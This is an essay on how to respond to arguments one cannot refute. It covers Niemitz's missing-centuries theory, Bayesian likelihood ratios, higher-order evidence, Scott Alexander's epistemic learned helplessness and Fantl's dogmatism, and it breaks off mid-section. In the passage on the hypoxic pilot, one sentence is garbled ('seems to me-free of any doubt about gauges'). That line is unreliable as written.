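# Epistemic learned helplessness and deference to experts as responses to arguments one cannot refute

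## What to do with an argument you cannot answer

Someone who can find no mistake in an argument may still have reason to think it may be wrong. Epistemic learned helplessness and deference to experts are two policies for this situation. Epistemic learned helplessness means not changing one's mind in response to arguments in a field where one cannot tell good arguments from bad. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named it in an essay of the same title. Deference means adopting a belief because a better-placed source holds it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. The philosopher Michael Huemer defended it in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*. Both policies go against what teachers of reasoning usually recommend, which is to weigh the arguments and follow the better one.

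### Three missing centuries

In *Did the Early Middle Ages Really Exist?* (1995), Hans-Ulrich Niemitz argued that about 300 years of history, from roughly 600 to 900, never happened. Another German writer, Heribert Illig, had proposed the idea in 1991. According to the theory, those years were added to the historical record later, and Charlemagne is fictional.

One of the arguments concerns the calendar. Julius Caesar's calendar year was slightly too long, so its dates slipped against the seasons, by 10 days in 1,257 years on Niemitz's figures. Pope Gregory XIII cut 10 days when he corrected the calendar in 1582, but over the roughly sixteen centuries between Caesar and Gregory it should have slipped by 13. On this argument, three days of drift are missing because the centuries that would have produced them never took place.

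A reader with no training in history can check this arithmetic, and it is right. If the reader wonders whether the Romans put the spring equinox on a different date, Niemitz replies that they used 21 March, as we do. If the reader then brings up tree rings, Niemitz answers that radiocarbon dates depend on tree-ring dates, and that the central European tree-ring sequence rests on only four suitable samples for the years around 720, where fifty is usual. Most readers would have no objections left by this point.

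The argument rests on the mistaken premise that Gregory was trying to restore Caesar's calendar, which few readers would think to question. His decree of 1582 removed ten days because the equinox had moved that far "since the Nicene Council", the church council of 325. The Library of Congress (2013) explains that he aimed to return the equinox to 21 March, the date the council had identified when it settled the rule for Easter. The drift from 325 to 1582 should come to ten days. Niemitz even subtracts 1257 from 1582, gets 325, and calls the result unbelievable.

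Tree rings also provide independent evidence, unavailable to readers in 1995, that the centuries happened. Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018), in *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*, measured radioactive carbon in 484 tree rings and found a sharp rise beginning in 774. The rise appears in the same year in records from 27 sites in the northern hemisphere and seven in the southern. If the tree-ring count contained 300 surplus years, every one of those records would need the same surplus.

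### Four responses

Before learning about Nicaea, the reader can do one of four things.

One response to an argument you cannot answer is to accept its conclusion. Socrates recommends something like this in Plato's *Republic*, where he tells his companions that they must go wherever the argument, like a wind, carries them.

Another response is to suspend judgement. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of ancient scepticism, gives a reply to anyone who puts forward a theory "which we are unable to refute". He says that the theory existed before the founder of its school was born, though nobody had yet seen it. The opposite theory may also exist now without anyone having seen it, so it is too early to assent.

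The reader can also find out what the experts think and adopt their view. Huemer calls this strategy Credulity. He uses the name Skepticism for the strategy of suspending judgement immediately. His third strategy, Critical Thinking, is to assess the arguments and evidence oneself and believe accordingly. A reader who follows this third strategy, looks at all sides and still finds no flaw in the argument will accept its conclusion.

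A reader who cannot answer an argument can also keep the belief they had before. In Plato's *Republic*, the character Adeimantus describes people who do this after talking to Socrates. They feel that each question leads them a little astray, until their small concessions add up to a heavy defeat and they are like weak draughts players with no move left. But he adds that "the truth is not affected by that outcome".

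In the calendar case, keeping the earlier belief and deferring to experts lead to the same conclusion, because the reader's belief in Charlemagne came from historians. But someone who grew up believing in astrology and now hears a good argument against it would have to give up the belief if they deferred to experts. Suspending judgement is also less cautious than it sounds, because a reader who does so in response to Niemitz's argument loses a true belief about the ninth century, and a persuader who only wanted to spread doubt has succeeded.

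### Choosing a rule

Accepting Niemitz's conclusion would have been a mistake, but that alone is a poor reason to reject the first response, because some arguments that laypeople cannot answer are sound. Ideally, a layperson would accept the sound arguments and reject the rest. Someone who cannot tell them apart has to choose one rule for treating them all. The natural test of such a rule is how often it yields true beliefs over all the arguments the person will meet.

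Huemer makes the same point with measuring devices. If one device is right 80% of the time and another 60%, anyone who could use only one would choose the first. It makes no difference if the less reliable one is the person's own eyes or judgement.

Suppose someone meets 100 arguments they cannot answer, each against something they believe, and 20 of the conclusions are true. Accepting every conclusion would leave them with 20 true beliefs and 80 false ones, while keeping all their original beliefs would leave them with 80 true and 20 false. Suspending judgement each time would leave them with no beliefs on these questions, which may be better or worse depending on how much they mind being wrong. If 80 of the conclusions were true instead of 20, the first two results would be reversed.

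The mix of arguments a person meets matters a great deal, and it isn't a random sample of possible arguments. Salespeople, campaigners, and enthusiasts who have spent thirty years on one theory all work at making their case hard to answer, whether or not it is true. Someone who accepts whatever they cannot refute will end up believing what the most skilful of these people want them to.

### How far an argument should move someone

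Probability theory offers a way to put this more exactly. The prior is the probability one gives a claim before hearing the argument. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them, and is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds one should give the claim after considering the evidence. Suppose one car in ten of a certain age has an engine fault, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The warning light comes on in 90% of faulty cars and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 9. The light therefore raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, but the car is still probably fine.

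With an argument, the evidence is that the reader has met such a convincing case. Its likelihood ratio is how much more likely the reader would be to meet such a convincing argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose this ratio is also 3. A reader who gave the missing centuries a 1 in 10,000 chance should now give them about 3 in 10,000. A reader who gave some other claim a 40% chance should move to 67% on an argument no more convincing than Niemitz's. "Accept" and "keep the earlier belief" are therefore both too crude as rules, though keeping the earlier belief is close to right for very improbable claims over a wide range of ratios.

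If the ratio is exactly 1, the argument should not change anyone's belief. Alexander argues for keeping one's prior because, where false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is not evidence that an argument is true.

### Evidence about the reader

A person's knowledge about their own reasoning can lower the ratio even if it has no bearing on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot called Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

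Her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Philosophers call the gauge readings first-order evidence, meaning evidence about the question, and the altitude higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about her ability to judge the question. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) contrasts the second kind with an updated weather forecast, which gives a person reason to change their mind without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. The altitude reading does suggest that she reasoned badly, but it gives no reason for doubt to someone on the ground working from the same charts.

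If pilots at that height are as likely to conclude "yes" when the answer is no as when it is yes, then the likelihood ratio of "I worked it out and the answer was yes" is 1, and Aisha's odds should be the same as before she did the sum. Going over the gauges again and finding that they support her would not change this, because she would be checking her reasoning with the same impaired reasoning.

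Some philosophers disagree. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow the gauges, since a fact about altitude does not cancel what they show. Horowitz and Schoenfield point out a cost of discounting, too: it predictably leads a perfect reasoner away from the truth, as it does here. But Horowitz also describes what happens to a pilot who ignores the warning on one flight after another. She could count each of her own answers as a success, and conclude from this splendid record that hypoxia never affects her. For the choice of a policy this second point seems to me-free of any doubt about gauges:

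 of the pilots who feel sure at that altitude, half are wrong, and none of them can tell which half she is in.

A layperson reading Niemitz is in a similar position, with the large difference that Aisha knows her figure. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an approach on which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. But hardly anyone has a record of how often they have been right about medieval chronology.

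### Evidence that an advocate has chosen

Even a perfectly clear-headed listener has to allow for how the speaker chose the facts. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may not legally say anything false, but may leave things out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the listener updates on each such remark as it comes, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the listener believe anything.

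Yudkowsky's simpler version uses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third, with both equally likely at the start. Each head on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the heads-leaning coin. Someone flips it ten times and reports, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability of a heads-leaning coin could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Working it out for three different speakers gives:

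| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio for the heads-leaning coin | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any result | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Wanted to suggest heads, and named three heads at random from those available | about 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Named every head there was | 1 to 16 | 6% |

In the last row, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means they were tails. The middle row represents an advocate. A tails-leaning coin gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time, so an advocate who wants three heads can usually find them.

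This bears on a small dispute about whether a hired arguer's case is evidence. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky writes that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, so making one is some evidence for the claim. With ten flips dkl9 is right, because the advocate sometimes cannot find three heads. With a thousand flips the advocate would practically never fail to find them, and the ratio would be 1.

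Niemitz's subject is much more like the thousand flips, because the early Middle Ages left buildings, coins, chronicles and buried town layers from Germany to Persia. From all this he presents a chapel in Aachen whose arches look two centuries too early, Arab coins with the portrait of a long-dead Persian king, and a dig in Frankfurt that found no layer between 650 and 910. He need not have been paid to choose this way, since sincere enthusiasts also select their evidence.

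Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that its advocate may be holding back facts. People who already know the best case for their own side have no reason to suppose that more facts in its favour are being withheld, so a new fact against it counts in full. The suspicion applies to someone hearing one side of a question for the first time. Listening to two opposed advocates removes much of the problem, since each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out, though this works less well when a question has more than two sides.

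### Where the positions divide

People can agree on all of this and still choose different responses, because they disagree about the size of the likelihood ratio. A layperson who ignores convincing arguments discards good information if most of those arguments have true conclusions, but loses little if whether an argument convinces depends much more on the arguer's skill than on the truth. The size of the ratio is a question of fact, and it may well differ between medieval chronology and the choice of a washing machine.

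Deference also depends on whether a layperson can tell who the experts are. Huemer defines experts as intelligent, well-informed people who have spent considerable time on the issue, which assumes that others can pick them out. This is easy with the missing centuries, but harder when the people who have studied a claim most closely are mainly those who believe it. The economist Philip Trammell describes how this can happen when the case for a claim is a long chain of plausible steps. Doubters drop out at different steps, each rejecting something that most others accept. Even if the claim is false, those who remain can then say that nearly everyone who has engaged with the arguments agrees, and that almost everyone else thinks each doubter's objection is wrong.

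Rejecting arguments you cannot answer also risks missing a conclusion that is strange and true. The tally of 100 arguments above counted every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Being wrong about Charlemagne does most people no harm, whereas ignoring a correct warning about a contaminated well could be fatal. Alexander concedes that everyone else can lose out too, because the people who never learn to distrust arguments are the only ones who can find out that something basic is wrong. However, high stakes do not make a claim more probable, and a persuader can assert them as easily as anything else. They bear more directly on what to do than on what to believe. People can buy fire insurance without thinking their house will burn down, and someone who doubts the warning about the well can still have the water tested.

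## Refusing to update: epistemic learned helplessness

Alexander's case for keeping one's earlier belief began when a friend in business complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible thing to teach people. He explained why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he published on LiveJournal in January 2013 and reposted with small changes in June 2019. Psychologists say that animals show "learned helplessness" when, after electric shocks they cannot avoid, they stop trying to escape even once escape becomes possible. Alexander has similarly given up on evaluating certain arguments, but he thinks he is right to do so.

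### Velikovsky and his rivals

When he was young, Alexander read books of pseudohistory. The best he found was *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who held that historians had misdated ancient Egypt by about five centuries. The book seemed so obviously right that Alexander could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously right, and he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and changed his mind several more times.

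He resolved his doubts mainly by reading other pseudohistorians. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all had evidence he could not answer, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. Since each theory had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough about the Near East to judge for himself, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology say.

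If someone has a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, Alexander would rather not hear it. If they insist, he will say that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. In a discussion of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, one reader objected that Alexander shouldn't say the argument makes sense when, by his own account, he cannot tell whether it does. Another pointed out that understanding an argument is very different from being unable to counter it. Someone who has followed every step of a short proof understands it, but a reader who follows every step of Velikovsky's argument still has to trust his facts about ancient texts and trust that he left out nothing important.

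Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning nearly everywhere else. He thinks people with little education should apply it much more widely, because he could out-argue them on most topics, and so could a politician, a dishonest businessman or a smooth-talking partner. Their sensible defence is to let nobody convince them of anything that sounds weird.

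Some early commenters on the essay thought that Alexander gave up too early. One, who had no training in biology, had learned to judge medical papers well enough by checking the statistics, the number of subjects and how many separate assumptions a claim needed. Another, Chris Hallquist, had found that it eventually becomes clear who is right in the dispute over creationism. Alexander replied that creationism is a special case, because experts on evolution have written point-by-point answers to it, whereas historians rarely answer pseudohistorians. A layperson's ability to judge a dispute therefore depends partly on whether anyone competent has replied.

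### The Bayesian argument

Alexander calls his refusal "the correct Bayesian action", which is true if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Suppose a reader gives Velikovsky's chronology a 2% chance of being true before opening the book, which is odds of 2 to 98. The table shows how probable the reader should consider the chronology after finding the book convincing, for three levels of skill at resisting false theories.

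| Chance that a true theory would convince the reader | Chance that a false one would | Likelihood ratio | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | about 17% |

Even the reader in the last row, who falls for only one false theory in eleven, should think that Velikovsky is probably wrong. Raising 2% to an even chance requires a ratio of 49, which nobody who falls for more than about one false theory in fifty can reach. Nearly all readers are therefore right to reject the conclusion. Only the reader in the first row is right to ignore the argument, since a rise from 2% to 17% may well justify looking further.

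The writer Gwern Branwen found a gap in this reasoning when he commented on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He imagined someone who is wrong about half of what they believe and lives where 90% of the arguments they hear are true. Although the false arguments there are exactly as convincing as the true ones, this person would do better to believe every argument they hear. Another commenter replied that it would be hard to end up with so many false beliefs in such a place.

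Branwen's example is odd, but it shows that Alexander's conclusion follows only if false theories find advocates about as easily as true ones. In the example, the fact that someone argues for a claim is strong evidence for it, even though how convincing the argument sounds is no evidence. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand and has a 90% chance once somebody argues for it, the existence of the argument has a likelihood ratio of 9. Alexander's assumption is plausible for lost civilisations. The ratio could even be below 1 there, because a sound case for redating Egypt would normally appear in archaeology journals, so finding it only in a popular paperback counts slightly against it.

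### What the rival theories show

Alexander's example of rival pseudohistorians also gives a way to estimate the ratio. At most one of several mutually incompatible theories is true, so a reader convinced by *n* of them has accepted at least *n* − 1 false theories. For the four theories of the Flood, that is at least three.

Three cases are too few to show that the reader always falls for false theories. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives an estimate that false theories convince the reader four times out of five, or 80% of the time. A true theory cannot convince the reader more than 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 100/80, or 1.25. A 2% prior then rises to 2.5% at most.

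This estimate has to include the theories that failed to convince. Suppose the reader had tried twenty incompatible theories and found only four convincing. At least three of nineteen false theories would then have convinced the reader, or 19% after the same correction. The ratio could be as high as 5, which could raise the 2% to nearly 10%. Alexander writes that all the authors he sampled seemed to have insurmountable evidence, so he is much closer to the first reader.

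The LessWrong discussion of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests why Scott Alexander found so many good cases for false theories. Fringe theories with weak arguments attract no followers, so people mostly hear of the ones that sound strong. Most people who hold the orthodox view have also never looked up the reasons for it. One commenter thought they could easily lose an argument about plate tectonics to someone who believes that the Earth is shrinking.

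A reader can reach a similar estimate without trying any rival theories. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, Anna Salamon (2010) warns people whose beliefs swing back and forth with whatever they have just read, as Alexander's did, that they should never be able to predict which way their probabilities will move. This follows from the rules of probability, because a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a reader gives Velikovsky 2% and thinks there is an 80% chance that his book will be convincing. Being convinced can then raise the probability to 2.5% at most, since 80% of 2.5% is already the full 2%.

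Salamon concludes that if reading books in favour of a view would predictably move you towards it, you should move towards it already. Alexander's experience shows that this advice is incomplete. The arguments for each of four incompatible theories would have largely convinced him, but he could not give all four a high probability at once. He could instead expect to be convinced, and treat being convinced as weaker evidence when it happened.

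The argument from incompatible theories has two weaknesses. The first is that it doesn't support the historians. Their account is also incompatible with Velikovsky's, and their rebuttals convinced Alexander as thoroughly as Velikovsky's replies did. Suppose a reader gives the historians' account a 92% probability and each of four rivals 2%. If all five have equally convincing defenders, the probabilities don't change, because each is multiplied by the same amount. The historians stay ahead only because they started ahead. Alexander favors them because they are prestigious people with professorships, so his refusal to update rests on deference to experts.

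The other weakness is that rival theorists may agree about something important. People who disagree about which catastrophe caused the Flood can all think that historians have missed an enormous one, and their disagreement is not evidence against that shared claim. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* (2023), Alexander recalls that as a teenager he believed the writer Graham Hancock's theory of a lost ancient civilisation. He even learned to scuba dive and saw what looked like the underwater pyramids Hancock had described. He noticed that different books put Atlantis in the Atlantic, the Pacific and Antarctica, but for a while he could more or less fit them into a single story.

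He gave that story up because it had even more anomalies than the historians' account, and because he had learned enough geology to see how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial. So he changed his mind partly by judging the evidence himself, which he advises people like him not to do in the earlier essay. This took five years, and he blames the delay on sceptics who mocked believers in Atlantis without explaining the pyramids.

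### Refusing to admit any possibility

Alexander goes further than his Bayesian argument allows when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. If a theory has a 2% chance of being true, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves that chance at 2%. Someone who rejects fifty such theories should expect to be wrong about one of them.

Treating the chance as zero also means that no later evidence could change the person's mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Neither a newly discovered inscription nor an announcement by every archaeologist in the world that Velikovsky had been right would make a difference. Alexander can hardly want this, since he holds the archaeologists' view because it is theirs. He may be describing how he ends an unwelcome conversation more than what he believes, but someone who took him literally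 would be unable to correct a mistake.

### Inheriting a bad prior

How well keeping one's prior works depends on how accurate the prior is. Someone who grew up among followers of Velikovsky might be 98% sure that he was right. If she cannot tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, a historian's case will sound no better to her than Velikovsky's, and under Alexander's policy she would stay at 98%. Alexander recognises this problem when he says that in some circles rejecting astrology is what sounds weird.

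A law student commenting on the 2019 repost of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gave an example of stubbornness that seems to have worked. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law allowing compulsory sterilisation. The student had researched the history and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student did not know whether to credit Butler's Catholicism, his cantankerous character or luck, and thought Butler was wrong about everything else.

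Resistance to argument has also protected much worse beliefs. Phil Goetz (2009) points out in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* that Americans long professed that all people are equal without concluding that they should free slaves or let women vote. Many could presumably have given an abolitionist the same answer that Alexander gives about the Bronze Age.

Borrowing a prior from experts helps with this problem, but not when the argument is that the experts are unreliable. The 2013 version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* includes an example that Alexander cut from the repost. In *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, the journalist Gary Taubes attacks mainstream diet advice. Alexander found the book terrifying because it made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong. He had no good way to decide whether to dismiss Taubes as another Velikovsky or stop trusting the establishment.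 If he stopped trusting it, he would not know how much of medicine to reject, or whether he had to read the studies in favour of homeopathy with an open mind.

Alexander concedes that the policy also means losing people who can discover basic errors. He sees a greater risk that people without such caution will become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky. One commenter, who thought that ordinary people already refuse too much, would gladly accept more homeopaths and terrorists in return for a more rational population. Alexander answered that loosening people's caution would produce many of both for each person whose thinking improved, though neither of them had any figures.

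Epistemic learned helplessness does less harm than it first appears to, because it applies only in fields where a person cannot tell good arguments from bad. Archaeologists can still change their minds about the Bronze Age, and everyone who relies on them can follow. The remaining risk is that non-specialists will miss discoveries that specialists refuse to consider.

### Taking ideas seriously

Alexander's friend was defending an ideal that members of LessWrong call taking ideas seriously. The forum's entry, *Taking Ideas Seriously*, describes it as the habit of noticing when a new idea should have major ramifications. Many people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, so that a scientist may be strict about evidence at work but never think of applying the same standard to religion or politics. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), Salamon argued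 that many of the reasoning techniques taught on LessWrong are in effect ways to break down these compartments. Doing so can help people act on good ideas sooner, but according to the forum's entry, taking ideas seriously can also leave them vulnerable to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to evaluate them.

Goetz had already argued that the compartments protect people. Those who grow up in a religion learn which rules everyone quietly ignores, but new converts sometimes try to follow the text. He remembers missionaries' stories of converts who expected God to cure their diseases, or who decided that everyone in the village had to confess every sin against anyone else there. Goetz uses the term "cultural antibodies" for the habits that prevent such behavior. He notes that these habits are often highly illogical, so someone who learns to reason more consistently may lose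 their protection and keep the dangerous belief.

Terrorists are Alexander's main example of people who take ideas seriously. He had read that many of them were engineers, and suggested that a clever engineer has never been "burned by arguments above his skill level" and so has never learned to distrust them. In his account, such an engineer becomes a terrorist when Osama bin Laden offers him a really good argument for terrorism. Someone with more experience of losing arguments replies that you can prove anything with arguments, and doesn't join.

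Gambetta and Hertog did find, in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, that people with an engineering education were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as the share of engineers among students in Islamic countries would predict. But their research fits badly with Alexander's explanation that engineers have no defence against clever arguments. If that were the whole explanation, engineers should turn up in any movement with clever recruiters. In their book *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog report that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

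Gambetta and Hertog attribute the pattern to a mix of frustrated ambition and a mindset that suits some ideologies better than others. Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* explains that this would account for the relatively small number of radical engineers in Saudi Arabia, where engineers easily find good jobs. It adds that engineers in Turkey and Iran were more prone to become left-wing radicals, so the link with particular ideologies is not fixed. Still, if engineers became radicals only because nobody had ever out-argued them, their job prospects should make little difference.

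Alexander's other example, cautious doctors, is more persuasive. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies, and then complain that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is correct, a doctor who changed treatments after every new study would follow a false finding at least half the time. Responsible doctors wait for repeated trials and for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and they rely on institutions that evaluate the evidence for them. They give little weight to evidence that is often misleading, but they do change their minds when findings survive further tests. This makes them a better model than Alexander's own response to arguments about the Bronze Age.

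Even the cleverest people Alexander knows decline to take some ideas seriously. He has never heard a coherent objection to Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, or to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth paying for. Yet he has never met anyone who fully accepts these arguments and lives by them. This is weaker evidence that people refuse to believe them than it looks, because some conclusions have few practical consequences. One commenter went from almost 0% to about 60% on the simulation argument but could not see what he should do differently.

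Alexander concludes that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. At the very least, he says, it should be the last skill a person learns, after all the skills that help them know which ideas are correct. A LessWrong commenter suggested a slightly different order, in which people are careful about accepting beliefs but take seriously the ones they have accepted. On that version, taking ideas seriously hardly conflicts with Alexander's policy, which governs what to believe rather than what to do about it.

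Salamon answers that people can learn when to trust their reasoning. She uses the name Ostrich Theory for the idea that we will act more sensibly if we don't think any further, and admits that the evidence for it is not bad. One of her examples is Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote a treatise on technology and murdered people for its cause. But she compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. You can listen safely once the friend's track record has shown you what they tend to get wrong.

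Someone who always refuses to evaluate arguments will never build such a record. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander suggests practising on questions where the experts are unusually united, seeing whether you reach their answer, and working out where you went wrong if you don't. A reader who tried this on ten false theories and fell for six would have a rough figure for the second column of the table above. The figure would probably overestimate the reader's ability to spot false arguments, because it is much easier to find a flaw when you already know there is one.

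## Knowing an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

People can sometimes be sure that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that a runner can never finish a race because the runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Philosophers still discuss the right answer, but people who have never heard any answer know the conclusion is false because runners do finish races.

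False proofs in algebra have the same effect. Let *a* and *b* both equal 1. Then:

- *a*² = *ab*
- *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
- (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)
- *a* + *b* = *b*
- *a* = 0

Since *a* is 1, it follows that 1 = 0. The mistake is in the fourth line, which divides both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A pupil who misses this would still be foolish to doubt that 1 and 0 are different numbers.

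In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that the same can hold for questions people seriously dispute, such as whether vaccines cause autism or whether human activity is warming the planet. Alexander refuses to change his mind because he can't trust his own judgement of certain arguments, whereas Fantl thinks people may often refuse because they know the conclusion is false.

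### What an open mind requires

In one of Fantl's examples, someone argues that Lee Harvey Oswald could not have fired three shots at President Kennedy in 5.6 seconds, because his rifle took 2.3 seconds per shot, or 6.9 seconds altogether. The standard reply is that the time is counted from the first shot, so only the two intervals between shots count, which take 4.6 seconds. Suppose the person who made the argument finds every step of this reply compelling and cannot say what is wrong with it, but remains exactly as confident as before. It would be bizarre for them to claim to be completely open-minded about the reply, even if they listened to it politely.

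According to Fantl, people are open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become significantly less confident in their own view if they spend time on the argument, find each step compelling and discover no flaw. They must also keep prejudice and fear from interfering, and follow reasonable standards of inquiry. He calls this conception Platonic because speakers in Plato's dialogues keep insisting that one must either refute an argument or accept it. It is demanding, since people who study every opposing argument carefully but would never change their minds count as closed-minded.

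In a 2024 symposium on Fantl's book, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested that an open mind might need only a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, answers that a scholar could spend a lifetime thinking about Zeno's arguments without being at all willing to stop believing in motion. He concludes that people should sometimes be unwilling to lower their confidence, and adds that it matters little whether this is called closed-mindedness.

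### From knowledge to refusal

Fantl's main argument has three premises:

1. You can know that a claim is true even after meeting an argument against it in which you find no flaw.
2. If you know a fact, you should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to lower your confidence in response to it.

Here, a misleading argument means one with a false conclusion. If you know that a claim is true, you can infer that every argument against it is misleading, so you should disregard those arguments.

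The first premise is the thesis of forward-looking dogmatism. Fantl intends it to cover arguments that would convince many people even if they had all your evidence. This excludes some easy cases, such as a murderer who hears that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer still knows who committed the murder, but people convinced by the fingerprints lack the murderer's memories.

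Fantl supports the premise by arguing that clever people are trying to construct convincing arguments on any controversial question, and that a layperson should expect to be unable to answer some of them. If the layperson's evidence was good enough for knowledge despite that expectation, actually meeting such an argument will often make little difference. He compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Sam sees his home in ruins in a magic mirror and wants to go back at once. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew evil things might be happening there.

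Refusing to change one's mind in response to an argument one cannot refute can be a form of modesty. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who says that someone faced with an apparently flawless argument has to decide what best explains their failure to find a mistake. If the best explanation is their own limitations, they should not change their mind.

This shows only that someone who already knows something can still know it after failing to find the flaw in an argument against it. Fantl argues, correctly, that people can have very strong evidence on controversial questions, but that leaves open how often they do. A reader who dislikes his conclusion can accept the rest of his reasoning and say that people know far fewer controversial things than they think.

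A glass of petrol illustrates the second premise. If you know that the glass contains petrol, you should refuse to drink it. One objection is that you might be wrong, so you should stay open-minded to be safe. Fantl replies by imagining a shipowner who reasons, "It's seaworthy and I'd better check whether it's seaworthy." This sounds absurd, and he concludes that anyone with a good reason to check should stop claiming to know.

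Routine checks make the shipowner's reasoning look less absurd. A pilot who watched the tank being filled may know that it is full and still go through the checklist, because pilots who always check will catch the times when they only thought they knew. Fantl allows that knowledge can require more evidence when the stakes are high, so he could say that this pilot does not yet know the tank is full. That reply saves the premise, but it makes knowledge hardest to claim on the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

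### The dogmatism paradox

The argument closely follows a puzzle that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't must then be misleading, and you should disregard misleading evidence. You could therefore decide today to ignore everything anyone will ever say in Tom's defence. Most philosophers think there must be a mistake in this reasoning.

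Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once a good witness gives Tom an alibi, you may no longer know that he stole the book, and then you no longer know that the alibi is misleading. Fantl agrees that surprising evidence can destroy knowledge. You know that George Washington was the first US president, but if historians generally announced that this was a hoax, you would stop knowing it and should become less confident. Fantl denies that unsurprising evidence always has the same effect. Where knowledge survives, he accepts what he calls "the unpalatable dogmatist conclusion", that you should disregard the evidence.

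Before the historians speak, you still know that Washington was the first president, so you should be unwilling to lower your confidence whatever they say, even though you should lower it once they have said it. Fantl accepts this odd consequence and compares your unwillingness to a disposition that would vanish as soon as anything tested it. But someone who follows his rule has no reason to let the test happen. They could turn off the television when the historians appear and keep their belief about Washington, which would leave them mistaken if the historians were right.

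### Why amateurs may be safer than experts

Fantl thinks that amateurs can often dismiss an argument more safely than experts can. He begins with a coin that may be weighted towards heads. One head is weak evidence that the coin is weighted, because a fair coin lands heads half the time. A thousand heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence, because a fair coin would practically never do that.

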